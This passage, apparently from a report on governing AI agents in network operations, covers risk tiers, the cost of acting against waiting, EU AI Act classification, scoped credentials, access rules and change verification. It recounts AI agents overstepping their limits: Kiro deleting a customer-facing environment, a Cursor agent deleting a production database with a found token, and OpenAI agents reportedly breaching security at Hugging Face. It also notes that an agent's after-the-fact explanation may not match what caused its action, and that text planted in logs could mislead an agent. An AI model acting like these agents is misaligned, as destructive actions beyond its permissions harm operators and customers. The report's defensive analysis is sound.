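Thirteen systems are too few for percentages, and no second person independently repeated the screening and coding of sources. Companies may also have good, unpublished records of agents making changes. The survey therefore shows a lack of public evidence, not evidence that such agents fail. An operator with no records of its own still has little evidence to rely on when a vendor offers an agent that changes routers by itself.

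### Sorting five tasks

Three properties of a task help decide who should do it: whether someone can undo it, how much of the network a mistake could affect, and how much harm a delay would do. The last column of the table below gives a cautious starting point.

| Task | Undoing it | Blast radius | Urgency | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading counters | Nothing to undo | Almost none, unless constant queries overload the device | High during a fault | Agent alone |
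| Drafting a diff | Delete the draft | None until somebody applies it | Moderate | Agent alone |
| Resetting one routing session | No undo, but the session normally rebuilds itself | Traffic using the routes learned over that session | High if the session is stuck | Agent alone, for listed sessions |
| Changing a routing cost | Easy to restore the old value, but not the lost traffic | Every path the traffic might move to | Varies | Person approves |
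| Updating firmware | Slow, and sometimes requires a visit to the site | One device, or thousands if the update is faulty | Usually low, except for security flaws | People plan and schedule it |

When deciding whether an agent may make a change alone, an operator should ask how quickly customers would recover from it, as well as how quickly an engineer could reverse it. Changing a routing cost is more dangerous than resetting a session, even though an engineer can restore the old cost with one line and nobody can undo a reset. The diverted traffic may overload other links before anyone restores the old cost.

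A task's risk also depends on where in the network the agent performs it. Resetting a session with one small customer interrupts that customer's service for a minute or so, but resetting the session with a carrier's main supplier of internet routes could disrupt traffic across the country. The operator therefore has to approve combinations of task and place, such as "reset sessions with customers on these 40 edge routers". The next section describes the permissions that enforce such a decision.

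Smith and Palin (2026), in *Governance Framework for AI-Mediated Autonomous Network Device Management*, arrive at a similar order. Their document is a March 2026 Internet-Draft from the networking company Arrcus and has no more official standing than the ICON drafts. They rate clearing a session as medium risk and changing a routing cost as high risk. By default, an agent may act alone on tasks up to medium risk and must ask a person before doing anything riskier. They bar it from changing firmware altogether. They also bar tasks in which later steps depend on earlier ones, such as moving traffic off an interface, modifying the interface and moving the traffic back. That would rule out letting an agent do the link repair unsupervised.

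Bilal and colleagues suggest calculating a score for each proposed change, written Δ:

Risk(Δ) = α × Blast(Δ) + β × Novelty(Δ) + γ × (1 − Coverage(Δ))

Blast estimates the potential impact, and Novelty measures how far the change departs from patterns known to be safe. Coverage measures how well the available tests exercise the lines and behaviour that the change affects. The operator chooses the weights α, β and γ and a maximum score for each autonomy level. A change whose score exceeds the maximum, or that fails the policy and verification checks, doesn't go ahead automatically.

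The Novelty term guards against the Rogers mistake of trusting earlier successes. But because the formula adds its terms, low novelty and good coverage can offset a large blast radius, so a familiar, well-tested change to every core router could score lower than an unusual change to one office switch. A separate cap on blast radius would prevent this. The formula rightly omits urgency, which doesn't make a change safer. Urgency belongs in the comparison between acting now and waiting.

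### What waiting costs and what a mistake costs

Smith and Palin tell an agent to do nothing and call a person whenever it is uncertain whether an action would help. They argue that letting the trouble continue until a human responds generally costs less than a wrong repair. To test this with invented figures, suppose a fault costs the operator $200 a minute and a person takes 15 minutes to respond, so waiting costs $3,000. The agent could act immediately, but it is wrong 2 per cent of the time. A wrong session reset costs $50,000 and a wrong routing change costs $2 million.

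| | Session reset | Routing change |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of waiting 15 minutes | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Loss if the agent is wrong | $50,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Average loss per action at a 2% error rate | $1,000 | $40,000 |
| Error rate at which acting costs as much as waiting | 6% | 0.15% |
| Length of wait at which waiting costs as much as acting | 5 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |

The claim is literally true for both tasks, since $3,000 is less than either loss, but it compares the cost of waiting, which the operator pays every time, with a loss that occurs one time in 50. On average, letting the agent reset the session saves $2,000 and letting it change the routing loses $37,000, so inaction is cheaper only for the routing change. Smith and Palin's default permissions, which let an agent clear a session alone but require approval for a new routing cost, fit this result better than their general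 claim does.

Whether an agent should act alone also depends on how fast people respond. If the agent collects the evidence while the engineer is logging in, and the engineer can decide after four minutes, waiting costs $800 and is cheaper than letting the agent act alone, even for the reset. A well-staffed operations centre might therefore give its agents less authority than a small company would if its only network engineer may be asleep.

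The table leaves out mistakes by the engineer who responds. Suppose the engineer is wrong 1 per cent of the time. Waiting then costs an average of $23,000 for the routing change (the original $3,000 plus 1 per cent of $2 million), still much less than the $40,000 for letting the agent act alone. If the engineer is wrong 2 per cent of the time, like the agent, waiting costs $43,000, which is $3,000 more than not waiting. For the routing change, waiting is cheaper only if the engineer's error rate is more than 0.15 percentage points below the agent's. An operator shouldn't assume that a person will do better, since Rogers staff themselves deleted the filter whose removal caused the outage.

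The error rate is the least reliable number in the calculation. An operator would need to see about 50 resets in a row without a mistake to be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate was below 6 per cent. It would need to see about 2,000 routing changes in a row without a mistake to be equally confident that the rate was below 0.15 per cent. Both figures assume that the next task resembles the earlier ones.

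Average losses don't show every risk. Some operators could absorb a $40,000 loss many times over but not a single loss of $2 million. Errors may also happen together, because 30 agents running the same model can misread the same alarm in the same minute. Some of the harm also falls on people outside the company, such as callers who can't reach an ambulance, so an operator that counts only its own losses will give its agents too much freedom.

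Under Smith and Palin's framework, an agent that can't reach any person must stop making repairs and only monitor. They reason that nobody could step in if a repair did harm. This strict rule can become expensive if the wait is long, and a fault that cuts off communication with staff may last for hours, as one did at Rogers. After 3 hours and 20 minutes, the invented fault would have cost as much as the average loss from the routing change. Operators could prepare by approving one or two small actions in advance, such as restoring the last working configuration, instead of leaving the agent to choose.

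### Agents as first responders

Companies that run online services usually have an on-call rota, in which one engineer at a time answers alarms at any hour. Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that an agent should answer first and be able to page a human. He says that companies set their alarm thresholds high to avoid waking engineers. An agent can check every small irregularity, such as a 3 per cent rise in response time, and find problems before customers notice. It should fix what it can and call an engineer only for something new, with the evidence already collected.

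Tane is founding a company based on this idea, and his essay contains no measurements. The essay is less radical than its title suggests. He wants an investigation to end in a proposed change that an engineer accepts or rejects, although his diagram of the process also allows automatic fixes. He advises beginners to give an agent read access, let it investigate one noisy alarm for two weeks, and count how often the engineers reach a conclusion that the agent didn't. An operator could do this without letting the agent change anything on a router.

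Hochstein (2026), who writes about failures in complex software, replied the next day in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. He expects agents to resolve many incidents successfully but worries about those that are too complicated for them. Tane assumes that the agent will recognise such an incident and page someone. Hochstein instead describes agents that try a repair, make things worse and keep trying, so that people arrive late to a system in which the original fault is entangled with the agents' changes. They might even have to fight the agents for control. They will also have had less practice if they rarely handle incidents.

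He argues that better models may make this harder, because a system that can handle more kinds of fault has to be more complex, and its behaviour when it fails is then harder to predict. His main example is the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which OpenAI's agents broke through security barriers in pursuit of their task. The attack shows that agents can behave in ways their operators didn't expect, but it was a security incident, and he cites no case of an agent worsening a network outage. The AWS load balancers are a partial precedent, because engineers there had to switch off an automatic failover that was removing healthy equipment.

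The disagreement is largely about whether an agent can tell when a problem is beyond its ability. An operator can avoid relying on the agent's judgement about this. Smith and Palin require the agent to call a person after a fixed number of failed attempts, three by default, and after any automatic rollback. The operator could also alert the on-call engineer whenever an agent begins a repair. This would sometimes wake the engineer, but they would know about the incident before the third failure.

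Published practice is mostly cautious. In slides for a conference of reliability engineers, Papapanagiotou (2025) sets a target of under 30 seconds for an agent's first hypothesis, but makes the agent read-only by default. Any change needs a preview, a reason, a link to a ticket and a person's confirmation. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an agent that responds first when the company's software tests fail. In one case, it traced about 44 missing tests to a feature that someone had switched on that morning. The example is weak evidence about live networks, because Anthropic sells the model behind the agent and a failed software test doesn't interrupt phone service.

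Some vendors want to go further than Tane and promote the "dark NOC", a network operations centre with almost no staff. Agents there would have to handle exceptions as well as routine faults. TeckNexus found that no operator in its sample had removed the human reviewer from exceptions, which suggests that carriers have not accepted this yet. A vendor who promises such a centre should be able to say who will answer when the agent pages a human and how many incidents that person can handle at once.

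### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act applies its main oversight requirements to "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires the companies that develop these systems to make effective human oversight possible while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice unexpected behaviour and guard against trusting it too readily. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop it in a safe state. An agent that leaves one of two routers half configured when someone stops it might fail the last requirement. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

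Article 14 requires oversight that suits the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. It doesn't require a person to approve every action, so an agent that resets sessions on its own could comply if its supervisors can follow what it does and stop it.

It is less clear whether a network agent is high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. According to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), the entry on critical infrastructure covers AI intended as a "safety component" of digital infrastructure, road traffic management, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Critical digital infrastructure includes public telecom networks and cloud services, but probably not an ordinary company's internal network.

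The Act defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers the health and safety of people or property. A routing agent might meet the second part of this definition, because its failure could cut off emergency calls. But recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes safety components more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people and property, but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function. One example is a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. An agent that sets up customer connections or adjusts routing costs runs the network and doesn't protect it in this sense.

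On the narrower reading, most agents in this report would fall outside Annex III. The answer would be much less clear for an agent whose stated purpose is to keep emergency calls working during a fault. TM Forum's *Are telcos ready for the EU AI Act* quotes the opinion that operators "may well find themselves deploying high risk systems" because they use AI for network optimisation and security. Recital 55 weakens the security part of that argument, since it excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity.

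Official guidance hasn't settled which agents count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also says the examples in its guidelines are not exhaustive, so an agent that isn't among them is not necessarily exempt. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the EU has postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. An operator choosing an agent now will probably still be using it then, and should ask the vendor in writing for the product's intended purpose, because the classification depends on it.

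Cybersecurity agencies have acted sooner, but they have only issued advice. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the American agency for cyber and infrastructure security, announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, guidance it wrote with the NSA and the national cybersecurity centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The NSA (2026) presents it as a guide to the risks of agents in critical infrastructure, including defence. According to NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance*, it covers attacks on agents and harm from an agent's own behaviour, its components and its connections to other systems. Carriers are not legally required to follow the guidance, but one that ignores it may have to explain why to its regulator after an outage.

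## Limiting what the agent can reach and change

An operator that has approved an agent to reset sessions on 40 edge routers still has to prevent it from doing anything else. Operators set these limits through accounts, credentials and access rules, and two recent incidents show what can happen when they allow too much. Both involved coding agents, but network operations agents need the same kinds of access and can just as easily receive too much of it.

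### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system that customers use. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays the newspaper's account, which came from four people familiar with the matter. AWS reportedly treated such tools as an extension of the engineer running them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

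Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". According to its statement, the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. The region was one of two in mainland China. Amazon calls the interruption brief but doesn't give its length. It also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorisation by default. AWS has since made peer review mandatory for access to production, the systems customers use.

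The two accounts disagree more about blame than about what happened. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence but did not dispute it. In both accounts, someone had more access than the job required. Amazon is right that a person or a script with the same role could have deleted the same environment. But a person would probably have hesitated before deleting a live system in order to change it, so excess permissions may be more dangerous when an agent holds them.

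Other parts of the story remain unresolved. The Financial Times described a second outage involving another Amazon tool, and a senior AWS employee told the newspaper that both outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon first said that the second incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, and later called the claim that it affected AWS at all "entirely false". Fortune (2026) reported in March that internal Amazon documents prepared for a meeting had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that the reference disappeared before the meeting. Amazon replied that only one of those incidents involved AI, and that its systems had allowed a user error to have a broader impact than it should have.

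### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies and kept its database with a hosting company called Railway. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted that database. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

Railway has confirmed the central facts in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which Abdelwahab wrote on the company's behalf. The agent found a token, a string of characters that works like a password for software, on the user's machine. The token was long-lived and gave access to everything in the account. The agent used it to send a deletion request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give the service instructions. The API carried out the request immediately, whereas anyone who deleted the same storage on Railway's website would have had 48 hours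 to undo it.

Several well-known details come only from PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports his account. Crane says that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment (a separate copy for testing) when it met a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting the storage, which took about nine seconds. He also published the agent's supposed confession, which says it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test copy. Even if the confession is genuine, a language model generates such an explanation after the event, and the explanation may not match what led to the action. Abdelwahab gives a similar account of the agent's reasoning, but Railway's records would show only the request, not the conversation behind it. A press report in the AI Incident Database adds that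 the token was in a file unrelated to the task, whereas Railway says only that it was on the machine.

Crane initially wrote that the backups were gone too. According to Railway, the deletion only made them look unavailable, and the company restored the data within 30 minutes of speaking to him. Crane has confirmed the recovery, so the lasting damage was much smaller than the first reports suggested. He says the disruption lasted 30 hours.

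A narrower token would have prevented the deletion. Railway already offered tokens limited to a single project or to one environment within it, but Abdelwahab concedes that its website didn't make clear which one to choose. The 48-hour delay didn't help because Railway had built it into the interface people normally use, not the one the agent used. Networks can have the same gap. An operator's web console might require confirmation before it shuts down a port, while the router carries out the same request from a program without confirmation. The limit needs to be on the router or at some other point that every request must pass through.

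### A separate identity and narrow credentials

The agent should have its own account. Suppose an engineer is allowed to change any of 4,000 routers and the agent's task concerns 40. If the agent uses the engineer's account, only the model's judgement keeps it from changing the other 3,960. If the agent has its own account, the operator can restrict it to the 40, and the routers' logs will show which changes came from the agent. A supervisor can also disable the agent's account during an outage without locking out the engineer repairing the network.

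When many people can give the same agent work, a trainee who isn't allowed to change a core router might ask an agent that is. To prevent this, the software should permit an action only if both the agent and the person asking are allowed to take it. Wu and colleagues raise the harder case of an agent that creates helper agents during a job and passes permissions on to them. Companies designed their identity systems for people and predictable programs, not for agents that do this. An operator can avoid the problem for now by allowing only helpers that it has registered in advance, each with its own account.

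Credentials can be limited in time as well as in scope. For the link repair described earlier, the supervision system could issue a credential at 02:00 that works on two routers and expires at 04:00, so a copy left in a file would be useless after that. Railway now offers AI tools a connection that uses short-lived tokens and is limited to projects the user selects and a predefined set of tools. An agent could still use a permitted tool on the wrong selected project, so Abdelwahab's claim that these limits mean an agent can't "go rogue" goes too far.

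A separate account is also of little use if the agent can pick up someone else's password, as happened with the token at PocketOS. Engineers often work from shared servers where old scripts contain logins. Smith and Palin say implementers must not keep the agent's credentials in plain configuration files. They recommend secure storage or environment variables, which are values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Environment variables are the weaker option, since an agent that can run commands on the same machine can often read them. Keeping the credential in a separate program that carries out approved requests is safer, because the model never receives it. The operator can also run the agent on its own machine, behind a firewall that allows connections only to the 40 routers, so that a stray password for another router wouldn't work from there.

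### Reading, writing and single settings

An agent that only diagnoses faults needs no tool that changes anything. If an agent also makes changes, the operator can keep reading and writing in separate tools with separate credentials, and supply the writing tools only when a task calls for them. Giving the agent a general command-line tool removes this separation, because the same tool can display a counter or erase a configuration.

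The agent's read access needs limits too. A router's configuration may contain passwords, keys and customers' names, and whatever the agent reads usually goes to the company that runs the language model. Smith and Palin advise sending only the telemetry needed for the problem and leaving out credentials, customer data and complete maps of the network.

Write access can be much finer than "this router". Many routers accept changes through NETCONF, a protocol that lets programs read and edit configurations. A companion language, YANG, arranges a device's settings in a tree, so that each one has an exact address. An IETF standard, RFC 8341, uses these addresses for access control. Each rule names a part of the tree, the operations it covers, and whether the device should permit or deny them. The device goes down the list for the user's group and applies the first rule that fits. For the agent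 in the link repair, a simplified list could look like this:

| Order | Setting | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Routing cost of the one interface | Read or update | Permit |
| 2 | Passwords and keys | Any | Deny |
| 3 | Everything else | Read | Permit |
| 4 | Everything else | Create, update or delete | Deny |

If the agent tries to delete the interface, the router rejects the command under the fourth rule, whatever reasons the model has given. Ma and colleagues call for this degree of precision in ICON requirement CTL-3, with limits on the areas, devices, protocols and tools an agent may use, and on the individual settings and operations within a device.

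The operator can also let the agent prepare a change without letting the agent apply it. Some routers keep a "candidate" configuration, a draft that has no effect until someone commits it. An access rule can let the agent edit this draft but not commit it. If the router also accepts edits directly to its running configuration, the agent could skip the draft, so the operator has to block direct edits as well.

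Rules of this kind control which settings an agent may change, but not the values it may choose. An agent with permission to update a routing cost can set it to 11 or to 65,535, the highest value in the common routing protocol OSPF, where it has a special meaning. Smith and Palin would add a check that keeps the agent between 1 and 65,534 and normally leaves the top value to a person. That check would still have allowed the cost of 1,000 that overloaded the second path in the link repair. RFC 8341 also covers only NETCONF and RESTCONF, a related web-based protocol. An agent that also has a command-line login needs a second set of restrictions, though it would be better to remove the login.

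### Time windows and read-only periods

Another ICON requirement, CTL-2, would keep agents within authorised maintenance windows. The access rules in RFC 8341 can't restrict access by time, so something else has to enforce the hours. The operator can use credentials that expire, or have the supervision system add the agent to the permitted group at 02:00 and remove it at 04:00. If the agent starts a two-router change at 03:58, it may lose access after changing the first router and leave the job half done. The supervision system could refuse new changes after 03:30 and keep the last half hour for checking earlier changes and reversing them if necessary.

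Time windows suit planned work, but a repair agent has to act when a fault occurs, so the state of the network is a better basis for setting its access than the time of day. Under CTL-5, the supervision system could reduce an agent's access from read-write to read-only as conditions change.

Smith and Palin offer a possible trigger: their agent must stop making repairs when one round of measurements produces two or more critical alarms suggesting that routers are recomputing their paths, such as lost connections to neighbouring routers or a burst of path calculations. The agent continues to monitor and alert people. It stops making repairs because the routers may already be recovering on their own, and a further change could make them recompute everything again. A threshold of two makes sense for an agent responsible for one router, but in a national network, where a single cut cable sets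 off hundreds of alarms, it would prevent agents from making repairs much of the time.

A freeze can also do harm. In the failure of the three paths, a freeze would have stopped the agent from making a second bad change after path B went down, but it might also have stopped the agent from restoring the old cost on path A. The draft defines a repair so broadly that undoing a repair seems to count as one, although Smith and Palin elsewhere require the agent to undo changes that make matters worse. An operator should decide in advance which rule takes precedence.

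The switch to read-only should happen outside the agent, because an agent that has misread the network may not recognise that the network is unstable. Software can safely make this switch automatically, since a false alarm causes only some delay. A person should restore write access, because if the telemetry wrongly shows that the network has recovered, automatic restoration would let the agent make changes during a failure.

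### A fixed list of actions

Smith and Palin combine many of these ideas in one set of rules. The developer lists every action the agent could take, such as clearing a counter or resetting a session. The operator then makes an allow list of the actions it accepts for its own network, and the agent may perform only those on both lists. A block list overrides both. The software discards any other action the model proposes, so the model can't introduce a new kind of action during an incident. Repairs are off by default, and the operator must change two separate settings to turn them on.

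Each action must name exactly one target, for example one interface or one neighbouring router. The software rejects a request to reset "all" neighbours. An agent may change only the device to which the operator has assigned it, and Smith and Palin also limit how often it may act:

| Limit | Default | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs per hour | 5 | 20 |
| Repairs to one target in 24 hours | 3 | 5 |
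| Repairs to one target in 24 hours that the agent can't undo | 1 | 2 |
| Requests to the AI model per hour | 20 | 60 |

The software counts past actions from a stored record, so restarting the agent doesn't reset the totals. If the software can't read the record, it blocks the action.

The agent may never touch certain parts of a router. These include the interfaces engineers use for management access and the loopback interfaces, which are virtual interfaces whose addresses often identify a router to engineers and other routers. The software recognises these interfaces by name, for instance by "mgmt" or an initial "lo", and the operator adds others by hand.

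Finally, ten prohibitions apply regardless of the alarm, the model's advice or the operator's settings. Among other things, the agent may not delete a section of a configuration, alter the filters that control which routes a router accepts or passes on, or shut down all interfaces at once. It also may not run arbitrary commands, change its own rules or work without keeping a record. These prohibitions would have prevented an agent from causing the Rogers outage, which began when staff deleted a route filter. A ban on deletion would also have ruled out Kiro's reported plan.

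Strict rules make the agent less useful. An agent that follows this draft could not add the new route filter that setting up a customer often requires, or delete settings to clean up a half-finished order. Smith and Palin wrote the draft for agents that repair faults, and an operator would have to loosen its prohibitions considerably for provisioning.

The draft has also lapsed. Its header gives 25 September 2026 as the expiry date and its text gives 29 August, and both have passed. In July the IETF's document tracker listed only the original March version, and no renewal seems to have followed. Operators can still borrow from the draft, but they have little reason to expect products to follow it. Its acknowledgements credit experience with such systems on live networks, but the draft includes no data from that experience to show why the hourly limit should be five rather than two or ten.

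### What the limits miss

The limit of five repairs an hour applies to each agent, and each agent looks after one device, so a network with 200 devices could have 1,000 repairs an hour, or 4,000 at the maximum setting. The rule also doesn't spread repairs across the hour. If a faulty software update makes 200 agents misread the same measurement, each can use up its five repairs in the first few minutes. The supervision system could prevent this with a limit for the whole network, such as allowing only three agents in a region to make changes at once. CTL-5 would allow such a limit because it calls for coordination policies that cover several agents.

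The daily limit per target is more effective against programs that keep undoing each other's work. In the earlier example, an agent that kept raising a link's routing cost while another program restored it would have to stop after its third repair of the day.

A one-target rule, however, wouldn't have contained the failure of the three paths, which began with one valid change to one interface. Smith and Palin's limits would catch that change only because its high-risk rating sends it to a person by default. If an operator raised the agent's authority to cover high-risk actions, none of the other limits would stop it. The number of settings an agent changes is a poor measure of blast radius when traffic can move, and access rules can't predict where the traffic will go.

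Protecting the management interface has a similar weakness. Where management access depends on the same network as customer traffic, as it did at Rogers, an agent can cut engineers off without touching anything called "mgmt". Smith and Palin forbid any configuration change that could affect management access, but software can't enforce this rule with a list of names. It would have to trace the path that management traffic takes and work out how each change would affect it. A separate management network makes the rule much easier to apply.

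### Can fixed limits hold an unpredictable agent?

In the ICON paper, Wu and colleagues argue that agent behaviour "cannot be reliably constrained using predefined, deterministic rules". This seems to conflict with their own definition of control as a deterministic boundary, and with CTL-3, which calls for such boundaries.

Their objection is strongest against lists of forbidden behaviour, since probably nobody at AWS had thought that Kiro might delete an environment in order to change it. A list of permitted actions doesn't require anyone to predict such behaviour. If Kiro's role had not included deletion, it could not have deleted the environment, whatever reasoning led it to try. Smith and Palin apply the same logic when they fix the list of actions before the agent starts work.

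With a permitted list, an operator can sometimes calculate the worst case without knowing anything about the model's reasoning. Suppose an agent may only reset sessions with customers on 40 routers, each router has ten such sessions, and the limit is three resets per session per day. The agent can make at most 1,200 resets in a day. That would interrupt each of the 400 customers three times, for about a minute each time, which would be embarrassing for the operator but survivable.

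The calculation is much harder for routing costs, because the effect of each change depends on the traffic at that moment and on other changes. Several individually permitted changes can together cause an outage. ICON rightly argues that fixed limits need support from monitoring and from people who can step in. This is a reason to add those safeguards without relaxing the limits, which still determine how many routers an agent can damage before anyone reacts.

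Fixed limits also have to be complete. The account-wide token at PocketOS left a way around any restrictions the company thought it had, and OpenAI's agents broke through security barriers in the July attack on Hugging Face. An operator should therefore test the limits, for example by logging in with the agent's credentials and attempting forbidden changes on equipment that carries no customer traffic.

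Instructions to the model don't restrict what the agent can do, because the model can break them. In the confession that Crane published, the agent appears to quote a rule against guessing and then writes that it guessed. An agent can also be misled by logs, interface descriptions and tickets, which may contain text that somebody wrote to influence it. Smith and Palin want the model to be told its limits so that it proposes fewer actions it can't take, but they also require ordinary software to check every proposal. That software is part of the agent in their design, so an access rule on the router is a useful second barrier that still applies if the agent's checks have a bug.

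## Testing a proposed change before it reaches the network

Permissions limit which settings an agent may change, but operators still need to know what a particular change will do to traffic, so they test the configuration diff before anyone applies it. They begin with quick checks, such as whether the router will accept the lines, then calculate where packets would travel or try the change on a model of the network. In *Agentic AI and NetDevOps*, the Cisco engineer Carofiglio (2025) puts the usual process of design, review, laboratory testing and approval at more than three weeks, much of it manual. An agent can write a diff in a minute, so operators who use agents have a strong reason to automate the tests as well.

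### Syntax, intent and policy

A syntax check shows whether the diff is valid in the router's configuration language. It catches a misspelt command or a missing value, but not a valid line that does the wrong thing.

ICON requirement CTL-1, from Ma and colleagues, goes further by asking the agent to validate the operator's request, or intent, and to verify that the configuration it writes matches that intent in meaning as well as syntax. This is easier if software first turns the request into something a person can check. In *Towards Intelligent Network Configuration Management with LLMs*, Ding describes an operator who wants to block ChatGPT's websites in exam areas on weekdays in May 2025, to prevent cheating. A language model converts the request into a few fields: source "OpenAI", destination "Exam areas", application web service, and action "deny" during the stated period. An operator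 reading these fields would notice that the rule covers OpenAI as a whole. They might also realise that students could still use other chatbots, which comparing the request with the diff would not reveal because the gap is in the request itself.

A new rule also has to work with the old ones. Many routers apply the first filter rule that matches a packet, so a "deny" placed below an older "permit" may have no effect. Software can look for such conflicts, though Ding warns that simply comparing the rules' conditions produces false alarms.

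Policy checks apply the operator's standing rules to every diff, whatever the request. A rule might require a speed limit on each customer port or keep routing costs within a permitted range. The change for the link repair described earlier would pass all of these checks and empty the link, as the operator asked.

CTL-1 makes the agent responsible for verifying its own configuration, which is a weak check if the agent has misunderstood the request. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead separates the part of a system that generates proposals from the part that executes them. Verification then belongs to the execution side, where the agent can read the result but can't alter it.

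### Old and missing data

The data part of CTL-2 requires the agent to validate the "freshness and integrity" of its data about the network. Data is fresh if it is recent enough for the decision, and it has integrity if nothing has altered or truncated it in transit.

Suppose the agent in the three-path example reads the loads at four in the morning, when path A carries 30 Gb/s and path B carries 25. It calculates that B would safely carry 55 after the change. If someone applies the diff at nine, when A carries 70 and B carries 60, B receives 130, even though the agent's calculation was correct for the loads it read.

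Missing data can produce the same mistake. If one device has stopped reporting and the figures omit 35 of B's 60 Gb/s, the calculation gives a load of 95 Gb/s and the change passes. The software therefore has to mark the test as incomplete when a measurement is missing, rather than count the missing traffic as zero.

For configurations, a comparison is more useful than a time limit. The supervision system can compute a fingerprint, a short number derived from the full text, for every configuration used in the test. It computes the fingerprints again immediately before the change. If any differ, somebody has edited a router and the whole test must be repeated. The slow AWS program described earlier lacked this second check. Traffic always varies, so the operator needs to set a tolerance for it, for instance by requiring a new test if the load on any affected link has risen by more than 5 Gb/s.

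### How a configuration verifier works

Batfish is an open-source program that began at Microsoft Research and is now with AWS. It works from configuration files, so engineers can use it without touching a router. It first translates the files, which may come from several vendors, into a common format. Then it simulates the messages the routers would exchange and works out which routes each would choose. From these it produces a forwarding table for every router, listing where the router would send packets for each destination.

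The last step is to search for packets that break a rule. The addresses, ports and protocol number in a basic packet header take up 104 bits, which allows about 2 × 10³¹ different headers, too many to try one by one. Batfish instead uses header space analysis, which follows whole sets of packets through the network. This method treats each router as a function that takes in a set of packets and determines which of them leave through each interface.

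For example, an operator might prohibit visitors on the guest Wi-Fi from reaching any of the 256 addresses reserved for payment servers. An agent writes a filter that blocks only the first 128 because it has the wrong netmask, the part of an address rule that determines how many addresses it covers. The verifier starts with all packets from the guest network to the 256 addresses and finds that the filter removes only half of them. Since none should reach the servers, the verifier reports a violation and gives one of the remaining packets as a counterexample. An engineer who tested the filter by trying to reach the fifth server would have found it blocked. Carofiglio's demonstration of an agent-based testing system also used a wrong netmask, which the engineers corrected in a second version.

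*Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (2026) distinguishes data plane verification, which checks forwarding behaviour, from control plane verification, which checks that a configuration will produce forwarding behaviour that satisfies the operator's intent. A proposed configuration change needs control plane verification because no router has yet computed forwarding tables from it.

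A verifier is sound if it never misses a violation in its model. If a sound verifier reports that guests can't reach the payment servers, no packet from a guest can reach them in the model. The real network may still differ from the model. A bug in a vendor's software can make a router behave in ways its configuration doesn't explain, and the routes that neighbouring companies advertise may differ from those in the test. The model may also lack some features. Carofiglio notes that Batfish doesn't support SRv6, a technique for steering packets along chosen paths.

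Passing verification also shows only that a change satisfies the rules somebody has written. At Rogers, the deleted filter let so many routes through that the core routers ran out of memory. A verifier that did not model memory could have found that every destination was still reachable. A rule limiting the number of routes on a core router might have caught the mistake if the model included the full table of internet routes, but an engineer would have had to think of that rule beforehand.

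Software can write some of the rules through specification mining, which infers forwarding properties from a network's configuration. An operator can run it on the configurations before and after a proposed change and compare the results. If the change is meant only to move traffic off a link, but the comparison shows a new path from the guest network to the payment servers, something is wrong. However, the method treats faults already in the network as intended behavior.

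### Reachability passes and load fails

In the three-path example, the agent raises the routing cost of path A, which moves all its traffic to B. The checks described so far would give these results:

| Check | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Will the router accept the line? | Pass |
| Policy | Is the new cost within the permitted range? | Pass |
| Reachability | Can packets still get from one city to the other? | Pass, over path B |
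| Loops | Would any packet keep circling between routers? | Pass |
| Load | Would any path carry more than 100 Gb/s? | Fail, because B would carry 130 |

The reachability result is correct because a path exists, but the verifier has no data on how many packets will be sent along it. Carofiglio's list of Batfish's limitations includes "No traffic". Checking load requires a traffic matrix, a table of how much data travels from each entry point of the network to each exit. Software assigns each entry in the table to the route the verifier computed for it, then adds up the totals on every link.

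An agent that runs the tests may blur the distinction between the live network and a model of it. One of Carofiglio's slides shows a sample report from a test agent that had to confirm that no traffic was passing through a router called core1, so that engineers could service it. The agent's first query found traffic on the router. Its second, a reachability test, found no flows, and the agent reported success. Both results could be right if the first described the live network and the second a model with the change applied, but the report uses the word "currently" for both. The test also checks only whether core1 is empty, not whether the other routers can carry core1's traffic. A separate program in the same design predicts load, delay and loss, and someone could use it to check this.

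### Trying the change on a digital twin

A digital twin combines such tools with an automatically updated description of the network. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Network Digital Twin and Agentic AI based Architecture*, want a twin to model configuration changes, routing protocols and traffic, and to check a proposed repair for loops, address conflicts and conflicting security policies within seconds. Their Internet-Draft calls this a "risk-free environment". The trial itself carries no risk, but people may then act on a wrong result.

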